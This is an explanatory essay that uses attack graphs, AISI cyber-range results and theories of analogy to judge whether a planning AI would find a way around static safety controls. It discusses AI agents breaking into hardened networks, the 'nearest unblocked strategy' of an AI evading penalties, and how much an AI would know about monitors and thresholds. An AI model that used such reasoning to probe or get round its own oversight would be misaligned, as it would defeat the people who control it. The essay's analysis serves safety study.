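# What Automated Network Intrusion Shows About AI Getting Around Safeguards

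## Attack graphs, static safeguards and the argument that links them

Automated network intrusion is the use of software to break into computer networks with little or no human direction. A serious break-in takes many steps. The intruder gets into one machine, uses it to reach a second, gains higher-level access there, and continues until they reach something valuable. Software that does this has to plan these steps, and AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one action after another) have become good at such planning.

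The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI models' progress on cyber ranges, which are networks of real or virtual machines for practising or testing attacks. One of its ranges imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and a second, industrial one, and found that results improved steadily as models could use more computing power per attempt. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a model had succeeded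 in 6 out of 10 attempts.

Some people conclude from such successes that a capable planning AI would get around known safety controls in much the same way. If they are right, controls set once and then left unchanged deserve little trust.

### Maps of an attack

Security engineers were mapping multi-step attacks long before AI agents could carry them out. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States described a program to draw these maps automatically, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. They complained that existing scanning tools reported each machine's faults separately, with little indication of how one fault might help an attacker exploit another.

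Their remedy was the attack graph, a map of a network in which each point is a state of access an intruder can hold and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. "Ordinary user on the file server" and "administrator on the file server" are separate points, even though the machine is the same. An attack path is a sequence of links from the intruder's starting point to the goal.

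The program needed a library of known attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. It drew a link wherever the network and the attacker met the conditions for a step. Any path through the graph was a possible attack, including combinations of steps that nobody had yet tried.

Each link can also have a number attached, such as the time the step takes, its cost to the attacker or its chance of success. Phillips and Swiler proposed estimating these numbers from expert opinion, attack statistics and trials. An ordinary shortest-path search can then find the attack path most likely to succeed, if success on one link does not change the chance of success on the next.

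A small network will serve as the example throughout. An intruder on the outside wants to reach a company's database.

| From | To | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Web server | 0.5 |
| Start | Staff laptop | 0.6 |
| Web server | File server | 0.8 |
| Staff laptop | File server | 0.7 |
| File server | Administrator's machine | 0.5 |
| Administrator's machine | Database (the goal) | 0.9 |
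| Web server | Database (the goal) | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented. A 0.5 means that an intruder who already holds the point in the left-hand column and tries the action succeeds half the time.

This network has three attack paths. The shortest goes straight from the web server to the database, over a link that usually fails. The other two pass through the file server and the administrator's machine, and differ only in whether the intruder enters through the web server or the laptop.

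To protect the database completely, the company would need a cut, which is a set of links whose removal leaves no attack path to the goal. The two links that end at the database form a cut. No single link is enough, because the direct path through the web server and the path through the laptop have no link in common.

Other networks are easier to defend. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), Sheyner and Wing analyzed a model company network whose attack graph had 362 states. Taking one action away from the intruder reduced the graph to 213 states, and taking away another reduced it to 66. Their program also searched the full graph for the smallest set of actions the defender had to prevent, and found that every attack path depended on a single action.

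### Safeguards that stay put and safeguards that respond

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an agent from reaching a forbidden outcome, or to make that outcome harder to reach. The agent may be a burglar, a hacker or an AI system.

A static safeguard is set up in advance and does not change in response to what the attacker does. A front door lock is static, even if it is excellent and the owner replaces it every year, because it does not adapt to a burglar's actions during a break-in.

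Active response means people or systems that detect an attack under way and act to stop it. A night watchman who hears breaking glass and calls the police is one example. A cash machine that keeps the card after several wrong codes is another, because it detects the guessing and stops it, even though no person is involved. A burglar alarm that rings in an empty street is not an active response, because nobody acts on it.

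The same distinction applies to controls on AI systems. A fixed list of websites that an AI agent cannot open is a static safeguard, while a monitor that tracks the agent's actions as they happen and can shut it down provides active response. Real systems usually combine the two, which is one reason to be careful when interpreting claims that an AI got past a "safeguard".

Static safeguards are easy to represent in an attack graph because each one either removes a link or lowers the probability on it. Active response doesn't fit as well, since in the example network the chance of moving from the file server to the administrator's machine stays at 0.5 no matter how noisily the intruder arrived, and even if the staff noticed the intrusion an hour ago.

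Sheyner and Wing acknowledged the same limitation. The defender in their model can only sound an alarm, and they list steps to hinder an attack in progress among the complications they left out. Their graph also contained an attack path that did not trigger the alarm.

Current tests still have this gap. The Decoder noted that AISI's 32-step range had no active defenders or security monitoring. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that useful assessments now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because AI agents are too capable for simpler settings.

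### The argument

Written out, the wider conclusion rests on two premises.

1. Automated attackers find routes through networks whose defences are known.
2. A capable planning AI facing known safety controls resembles such an attacker in the respects that matter.
3. So it will probably find a route around those controls.

Good evidence supports premise 1, at least for some networks and some attackers. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the phrase "in the respects that matter" in premise 2. The word "probably" in the conclusion also needs justification. It makes the conclusion stronger than saying the AI might find a route, but weaker than saying it will certainly get through, since an AI can find a route without completing it.

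*The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, makes a version of this inference. It defines a hack as an unintended exploitation of a system's rules, which covers tax loopholes as well as break-ins. It describes a contest in which AI systems had ten hours to find flaws in unfamiliar software, use them against their rivals and repair their own copies. The essay extrapolates from such early examples to tax codes, banking regulations and political processes, and predicts that AI systems will find weaknesses wherever many rules interact.

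The essay also attaches conditions to its conclusion, which are easy to lose when people repeat it. Someone has to put the rules of the environment into a form the computer can use, and the AI needs a defined goal and feedback on how well it is doing. For that reason, the Belfer Center essay predicted that financial systems would be among the first affected and that ambiguity would protect most human institutions for a while. The prediction about ambiguity was based on the AI of 2021 and is now dated, because today's language models routinely work from loosely worded instructions. The conditions have held up better, since a planner still struggles when it cannot tell what its actions do or whether it is getting closer to its goal.

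Writers on AI safety have reached a similar conclusion without starting from hackers. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes what may happen when designers notice an AI pursuing its goal in a bad way and add a penalty for that behaviour. The AI's best remaining option may then be the behaviour most similar to the old one that avoids the penalty. For example, an AI told to make people happy but forbidden to give them heroin may well find another drug that does much the same. People behave somewhat similarly when a law bans a profitable scheme, often replacing it with one that barely stays within the letter of the law.

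*Nearest unblocked strategy* also states three preconditions. The AI must be searching for anything that satisfies its criterion, so that it keeps searching when one option is blocked. Its goal must leave out some of what people value in the matter. The domain must also be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure they have described every option similar to the forbidden one. The article contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a designer who rules out the centre square can check that none of the other eight works almost like it.

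These two arguments involve different environments and different kinds of safeguard. A network planner succeeds partly because someone has written down the available actions and their effects, whereas the neighbouring strategy in the heroin example exists because nobody could write them all down. An open-ended world gives an AI more ways round a prohibition but gives a planner less information to work with, so anyone who cites both arguments for the same conclusion should explain how these effects balance. The penalty in *Nearest unblocked strategy* is part of the AI's goal, whereas a firewall stands in an intruder's way without changing the intruder's goal.

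### How to test an argument from analogy

The argument in premises is an argument from analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general pattern. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is the automated attacker on a network, the target is the planning AI facing safety controls, and the further feature is finding a route. Arguments of this form can support their conclusions, to widely varying degrees, but they never guarantee them.

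In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse showed how to lay out an argument from analogy so that its weak points are visible. She listed the features of the source and the target in two columns and sorted them into three groups. The positive analogy covers the features the two are known to share, the negative analogy covers those on which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy covers features of the source when we don't yet know whether the target shares them.

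Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, which is a positive analogy. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, which is a negative analogy. Humans live on Earth, but the person asking doesn't know whether they live on the moon, so that is a neutral analogy. The argument is plainly bad, because being spherical has nothing to do with supporting life and having an atmosphere has a great deal to do with it.

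The same sorting works for the planning AI. The positive analogy includes two similarities: both the AI and the network attacker look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and both face safeguards that someone else put in place beforehand. There is at least some negative analogy, because a tester can reset a practice network and let the attacker try ten times, which is seldom possible with a bank or a laboratory. Much of the rest starts out neutral, including how much the AI would know about the controls and whether anyone would be watching.

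Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those shared features must help cause the feature that the argument attributes to the target. And the target must not turn out to lack any essential feature of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, that analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

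The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these rules helpful but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that lightning would be drawn to metal points too. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this one. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion someone is trying to reach, so no one can settle it just by comparing the two things.

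Counting similarities does not help either. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of equal length do too. Similarly, almost any conflict can be drawn as an attack graph. Sheyner and Wing point out that their formal model would suit a besieged city or an electrical grid under attack just as well as a computer network. The fact that an AI and its safety controls can be drawn this way is therefore very weak evidence that the AI would get around those controls.

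In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha makes his own proposal, which has two requirements. The first is a prior association, a clearly stated link in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. The second is a potential for generalization, which means there must be no good reason to deny that the same link could hold in the target.

His standard illustration is geometrical. Among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area, and someone conjectures that among boxes with a fixed surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The way to assess the conjecture is to write out the proof for rectangles, not to list the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes. If two adjacent sides add up to a constant *c* and one has length *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Calculus shows that this is largest at *x* = *c*/2, where the sides are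 equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed total and a rule for finding maxima. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the conjecture deserves to be taken seriously.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reduces the method to two questions about the critical features, which are the ones the result depends on in the source case. Is at least one of them known to hold in the target, and is it true that none is known to be absent? If the answer to both is yes, the conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating, but the test does not show that it is probable. A feature that nobody has checked does not count against the argument. So even if the argument about planning AI passes, the word "probably" in its conclusion will need other support. If the argument fails, the conclusion loses this support but could still be true for other reasons.

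The philosopher John Norton doubts that a general test for analogies is worth having. In his view, each good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases, and the only useful work is to establish that fact. Bartha concedes that no universal logic of analogy exists, but replies that people often reason well by analogy before anyone knows the covering fact, and that they need guidance at that stage. For this argument, the covering fact would be something like "planners that know a static safeguard find a way past it", which is still in question. On either view, the next step is to examine why the network attackers succeeded.

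Four explanations for the attack's success stand out: a route existed, the attacker knew where it was or could find out, nobody changed the network or threw the attacker out during the attack, and actions had the effects the attacker expected. Each may be a critical feature, and the reader can check each one before deciding what follows for safeguards.

1. **What did the result show?** Establish whether the software worked out a route or carried one through, how often it succeeded, and why there was a route to find.
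2. **What did the attacker know?** At one extreme is complete knowledge, the assumption that the attacker knows the layout, the weaknesses, the defences and the effect of every action before starting. Ask how close an AI would come to that with real controls.
3. **Could anyone respond?** A success against static safeguards alone says little about a defence that includes active response.
4. **How far does a network resemble the physical and social world?** Look for a closed action set, a situation in which someone has listed every possible action and its effects in advance.
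5. **What follows for static safeguards?** The answer depends on transfer, the degree to which a finding in one setting holds in another, and it may differ from one safeguard to the next.

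## Establish what the intrusion result showed

A headline saying that an AI "hacked a network" can mean one of three things. A program may have found an attack route in a written description of a network, without touching any machine. An AI agent may have completed a practice network whose builders left a way in. Or an agent may have broken into a network whose builders tried to leave no way in. All three count as automated intrusion, but they show different things about the attacker and the network.

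### Finding a route on a written map

Finding the best route through an attack graph is much like finding the shortest drive between two towns, except that you multiply the chances of success for each link instead of adding up distances. In the example network, an intruder who enters through the staff laptop has a 0.6 chance of success on the first link and a 0.7 chance on the next, so the chance of reaching the file server is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

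Logarithms remove the complication, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Chances below 1 have negative logarithms, so the program also flips the sign. The length of each link is −ln *p*, where *p* is its chance of success and ln is the natural logarithm. A link that always works has length 0, and length increases as the chance of success falls.

| Link | Chance | Length |
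|---|---|---|
| Start to web server | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Start to staff laptop | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Web server to file server | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Staff laptop to file server | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| File server to administrator's machine | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Administrator's machine to database | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Web server to database | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The standard search method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. It repeatedly takes the unvisited point nearest the start and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to each neighbouring point.

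1. The laptop is nearest, at 0.51. Through it, the file server is 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87 away.
2. The web server comes next, at 0.69. Through it, the file server would be 0.91 away, so the program keeps the laptop route. The web server also gives a first way to the database, with a length of 2.30.
3. From the file server, at 0.87, the program reaches the administrator's machine at 1.56.
4. From the administrator's machine, it reaches the database at 1.67, which beats 2.30.

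The best route therefore goes through the laptop, the file server and the administrator's machine. Converting its length back into a probability gives 0.189. The route through the web server and the file server is close, at 0.18. The route that uses the direct link from the web server has the fewest steps, but its probability is only 0.10.

The program never needs to revisit a point it has dealt with, because no link has a negative length and so a detour can't shorten a route. This saves a lot of work on large networks. Suppose 20 layers of two machines separate a start from a goal, and every machine connects to both machines in the next layer. There are more than a million routes from start to goal (2²⁰) but only 80 links, and the program checks each link once.

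Security companies have sold this kind of analysis for years. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) surveys software that plans attacks so that defenders can find their own weak points. It starts with a tool from Core Security, which had used attack planning commercially since 2010 and relied on a variant of Hoffmann's own planning program. Hoffmann wrote that, in practice, the tool was useful mainly for finding relevant attacks and showing security staff where to look in an overwhelmingly large system. Executing the attacks mattered less, and he assumes in the survey that nobody executes them.

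### What the search takes for granted

Most attack planning rests on an assumption called monotonicity: once an intruder has gained some access, they never lose it.

This makes the search manageable because, without it, a program would have to track every combination of gains an intruder could hold. In the example network, an intruder could gain control of the web server, the laptop, the file server, the administrator's machine and the database. Those five possible gains make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 50 would make more than a quadrillion.

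Under monotonicity, the program can skip nearly all of these. It starts with what the intruder holds, adds everything within reach, and repeats with the enlarged set until nothing new appears. Every round before the last adds at least one gain, so 50 gains take at most 50 rounds, plus a final round that finds nothing new. The program doesn't have to check whether taking the laptop first would spoil a later step, because monotonicity assumes that no step can spoil another.

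Hoffmann found the assumption throughout the research on attack graphs and thought it was intuitive, since an intruder who has a password or an access right usually keeps it. He noted that someone may detect the attack and end it, one large exception that his models left out.

Monotonicity means that an intruder who fails on one link keeps everything gained earlier and can try another. An intruder who tries each available link once is therefore more dangerous than the best single route suggests.

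- Half the time, they get the web server. They then reach the file server unless both ways to it fail, which gives a chance of 1 − 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.884. The last two links on that side have a combined chance of 0.45, and the direct link adds another opportunity, so the chance of reaching the database is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.884 × 0.45), or about 0.52.
- The other half of the time, only the laptop route remains, with its chance of 0.189.

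The average of the two is about 35%, nearly double the 19% for the best path. Treating 19% as the company's risk underestimates it, at least if nobody removes the intruder between attempts.

Hoffmann numbered eight assumptions that attack planners make. The first five in the table describe Core Security's planner, and the other three concern planners that allow for uncertainty.

| Assumption | What it means | How Hoffmann judged it |
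|---|---|---|
| Known network graph | The planner knows which machines connect | Unrealistic for an outside attacker |
| Known host configurations | The planner knows the software and settings on every machine | Unrealistic for an outside attacker and for the company's own tool |
| Static network | The attack does not change connections or settings | A limitation, but usually harmless |
| Monotonic actions | The intruder never loses access | Natural and widely used |
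| Actions are hops | Each action leads from one controlled machine to a new one | Reduces planning for a single target to a shortest-path search |
| Succeed or nothing | A failed attempt changes nothing | A simplification, since an attempt can crash its target |
| Outcomes depend on configuration | The same attempt on the same setup always ends the same way | Usually harmless |
| Apply once | The intruder tries each attack on each machine at most once | Prevents endless retries from guaranteeing success |

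The apply-once rule affects what a success probability such as 0.5 means. If each attempt were independent, an intruder would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the 0.5 may instead mean that half of all machines of this type have the weakness. Then the first attempt reveals whether this machine is one of them, and repeating it achieves nothing. Hoffmann considered the second reading closer to how most attacks behave. Two people could therefore use the same attack graph and numbers but reach opposite conclusions about whether a persistent attacker would get through.

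The assumptions about the network graph and the host configurations matter most for the argument about planning AI, because they supply the planner's model of the network. Core Security's own tool worked from an imperfect model. It first scanned the network, then gave the planner the most plausible guess about each machine.

Both answers a search can return, "there is a path" and "there is no path", are therefore true only of the model. Suppose the example company replaced its file server last week and nobody updated the map. The search will still return the route through the laptop, even if the new server has closed it. Or suppose the company has forgotten an old backup machine that connects the web server to the database. If it removes both mapped links to the database, the search will find no path, but an intruder who finds the backup machine can still get in.

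Hoffmann warned against treating the absence of an attack in the model as "proved safety". That conclusion would need a model that included at least everything an attacker could do on the real network. He considered such a model infeasible for modern networks because they are too large and change too much.

Attack planners are also limited to a list of known weaknesses. They can combine these in ways that nobody had noticed, but they cannot discover new ones. A successful search proves that a route exists only if the map of the network and the list are accurate. This is useful to a defender, who can check the machines, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who has no map.

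### Practice networks with a planted path

A cyber range is a stricter test because the agent has to carry out the attack on machines that may not behave as it expects. AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

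AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes both earlier ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. AISI also planted a weak route in each for the models to find, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI pointed out that Mythos Preview's improvement came from later work on an existing model, so estimates of what AI can do may go out of date even when no company has announced a new release.

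Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and about 31% to 83% for six. These ranges overlap considerably, so the results clearly show that the models could finish The Last Ones but give much weaker evidence of how far one model was ahead of another.

Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps must work and each has the same independent chance *q* of success, the whole attack succeeds with chance *q*³². A 30% success rate corresponds to *q* = 0.963, and a 60% rate to *q* = 0.984. Real agents retry and work around their mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an agent that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can double its success rate.

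Results from AISI's shorter tests are consistent with this. Those tests cover separate skills, such as analyzing a program to find a flaw. AISI estimates that the longest would take a human expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of these every time. Yet its newer version failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in sustaining a long attack.

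Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task in the shorter tests, to keep models comparable over time, but up to 100 million on the ranges. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, so a model that failed on a range might have succeeded with more tokens.

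A success on one of these ranges proves that the agent can find and complete a route, which no graph search can prove. Because the designers planted that route, a success does not show how often real networks contain one, or whether the agent could break into a network where nobody planted one. The planted route does make failures easier to interpret, since an agent that fails has missed something that was there.

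### Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted path

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to find out whether models could discover and complete an attack on their own in a company network with no intentionally planted route. Before the test, the network had gone through a security design review and threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack a system and how.

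The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review its security architecture. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration, and research and development. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that automatically looks for signs of attack.

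Each model began on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password proved that it had done so. Zorz noted that AISI gave the models this objective and nothing else.

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
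|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure most headlines used. The median run took almost three times as long.

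Some reports also contrasted those five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objected that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A fair comparison would need the time human attackers take on the same network. The five months do show how much care went into a network that was breached the first time it was used, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer.

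How the models got in is at least as informative as the score. According to Zorz, AISI described them in the technical report as forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A graph search could not have done this, because it can only combine actions that somebody has already written down.

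Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. More important, all the runs took place on the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy almost every time it tries, but Zero Energy is only one example, so they don't show how many hardened networks contain a route that such a model can find.

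The test shows a large difference under the same conditions between GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and the other models, released only a few months later. It does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol could never have found a route. Thesis9 reported AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### How much the caveats matter

The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI acknowledged that the models had in effect started from assumed compromise, as though an earlier attacker had already gained a foothold.

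In the example network, a head start more than doubles an intruder's chance of reaching the database. An intruder who starts outside and takes the best route has a 0.189 chance. One who starts at the file server has only two links to cross, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The head start's real effect on Zero Energy is unknown because nobody has published runs without the mistake. Thesis9 reported that AISI's next version will test outside and inside starts separately.

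The mistake weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside. It affects the claim that they can find an unplanned route once they have a foothold much less, because the target accounts and systems still had their protections. The mistake also shows how unplanned routes can arise, since experts spent months on the network and had its design reviewed, and it still contained an opening that nobody had intended.

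Several other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's might be. Zorz listed them from the technical report:

- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive information, including login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so a company that had updated since then might have closed some of the openings.
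- The automatic protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion.
- The goal was narrow. Recovering one password in scrambled form is a long way from stealing research unnoticed or disrupting a company.

The missing Windows protections are especially concerning because attackers commonly use stolen login secrets to move through a Windows network. Some of the models' steps might have failed if the protections had been on. We cannot determine from AISI's results how many would have failed, or whether the models would have found other ways.

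Other features of the range may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real organizations accumulate. That leaves an intruder less to explore, but also fewer weak points. The models had no internet access, and according to Zorz, better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved their performance. AISI accordingly called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' general ability, but the misconfiguration suggests that the result overstates what they could do by this particular route.

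AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI places on their help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards in place, as in public use. This also matters for the argument about planning AI, because the models overcame only the network's safeguards. They did not get around their own, which the testers had removed.

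KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that the NCSC called the result a significant increase in capability but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today. The agency considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. Both judgements fit the evidence. A result from one hardened network with a flawed router does not show that AI can break into all hardened networks, but many real networks have weaker defences than Zero Energy had.

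### Whether an automated attacker still needs a finished map

A good objection to citing automated attack planning as a warning about AI used to be that the planner finds a route because someone has given it a map of the network. Phillips and Swiler's program needed a description of the network and a library of known attacks. Core Security's planner needed every connection and every machine's settings. In 2015, Hoffmann called realistic simulation of a human hacker a daunting goal, partly because a real hacker starts without much of this information. The objection still holds for graph search.

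In Zero Energy, the models received a goal and a starting machine, and the builders had no route in mind. Two models found a way through in all 23 of their completed runs. They also developed techniques of their own that were not on any list of known attacks. Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had already weakened the objection that AI agents only follow a route people have laid out, because the agents had to find the route themselves. A sceptic could still reply that the builders had guaranteed a route and made it reasonably easy to find, but that reply does not apply to Zero Energy.

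Evidence from outside AISI's ranges supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models looked for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. These figures make it unlikely that the Zero Energy result came from some quirk of a simulated network. They also show that GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, still fails at most hard problems of this type.

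The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the change is recent. The older model could already find some unknown flaws in Irregular's tests, but it never put together a complete attack on Zero Energy. A long attack requires getting past many obstacles in a row, so a model that gets past each one only occasionally will almost never reach the end.

Premise 1 of the argument, that automated attackers find routes through networks whose defences are known, is too cautious for the newest agents, because on at least one hardened network they found a route through defences that nobody had described to them. Someone who rejects the wider argument can still argue that a planner needs a complete description of the safeguards in a laboratory, a bank or a government office, but must now explain why exploration would fail there when it worked on a network.

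## Check what the attacker knew

Core Security's planner started with a description of the whole network, while the agents on Zero Energy started with none. Whether an AI could get around a bank's or a laboratory's controls depends partly on how much it would know at the start and how much it could learn along the way.

Security testers classify their work by how much they know about the system at the start. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gives the usual labels. White-box testers have complete information, black-box testers have none, and grey-box testers have some, as an insider would. These labels are too coarse for judging an AI, which may know one aspect of a defence thoroughly and another not at all.

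### The parts of complete knowledge

Complete knowledge has several parts, and an attacker may have only some of them. The table lists these parts separately. It divides the defences into rules and thresholds because organizations often publish their rules but not their thresholds.

| Part | On a network | For a published safety control | Could a planning AI know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Which machines connect | Which checks exist, and in what order | Often in outline |
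| Weaknesses | Flaws in each machine's software | Steps that staff skip, or cases a check misses | Rarely, unless someone publishes test results |
| Rules | What the firewall blocks | What the policy forbids | Usually |
| Thresholds | How many wrong passwords lock an account | How suspicious an action must look to raise an alarm | Seldom |
| Effects of actions | What an attempt does to its target | How equipment, software and people react | Well for common software, poorly for people |

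Banks show the difference between rules and thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and both the rule and the figure are public. Banks are also widely known to run software that looks for suspicious patterns, but they do not publish the scores at which it raises an alert.

An AI's information about the controls on AI systems would probably be just as patchy. Developers publish safety policies and researchers publish designs for monitors, so a model may have learned the general rules in training or be able to look them up. It is much less likely to have information about which design a particular company uses, or which reviewer approves requests without reading them. Its information may also be out of date, because a company can change its controls after the model's training data ends.

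When people say, as in premise 2, that an AI faces "known safety controls", they therefore usually mean that it knows the rules. That is much less than knowing everything about the controls, and the remaining question is how easily the AI could find out the rest.

### Planning when the attacker has to find things out

An attacker with incomplete knowledge has to decide when information is worth the effort of getting it. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) modeled this decision as a planning problem in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*. They had in mind Core Security's tool, which had a record of which of a client's machines connected to each other but could not track every program that employees installed or updated.

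Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the attacker cannot see the whole of the present state. The model has six ingredients:

- **States**, written *s*. A state specifies the software on each machine and which machines the attacker controls.
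- **Actions**, written *a*. The attacker can scan a machine to learn about it, attack it, or give up.
- **Transitions.** *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* changes state *s* into state *s*′.
- **Observations**, written *o*. *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the chance of seeing *o* after action *a* has led to *s*′.
- **Rewards.** The attacker earns points for gaining valuable machines and pays for time and for the risk of detection.
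- **A belief**, written *b*. This gives a probability to every possible state.

After each action, the attacker updates the belief:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The sum runs over all the states the attacker might have been in, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this model an action always has the same result on the same software, so the attacker only has to rule out every state that contradicts the observation and scale up the rest. If eight set-ups are equally likely and a scan rules out four, each of the others goes from 1/8 to 1/4. If instead an attack that would have worked on only one of the eight fails, each of the other seven goes to 1/7.

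An attacker can therefore learn about other attacks from one that fails. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, give an example with two attacks on one machine. The attacker gains 100 points if either succeeds, each attempt subtracts 10, and one protective setting would block both. At first, the second attack has a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points, and it is worth trying. If the attacker tries the first attack and it fails, the protective setting is probably on. The second attack's chance of success falls to 5% and its expected value to −5 points, so the attacker gives up on both and looks for something else.

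Sarraute (2013), in *Automated Attack Planning*, developed this model alongside two simpler ones, and the three differ in what a failed attempt teaches.

| What the planner works from | What it learns from a failure | Networks it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge | Nothing, because the plan allows for no surprises | Medium-sized |
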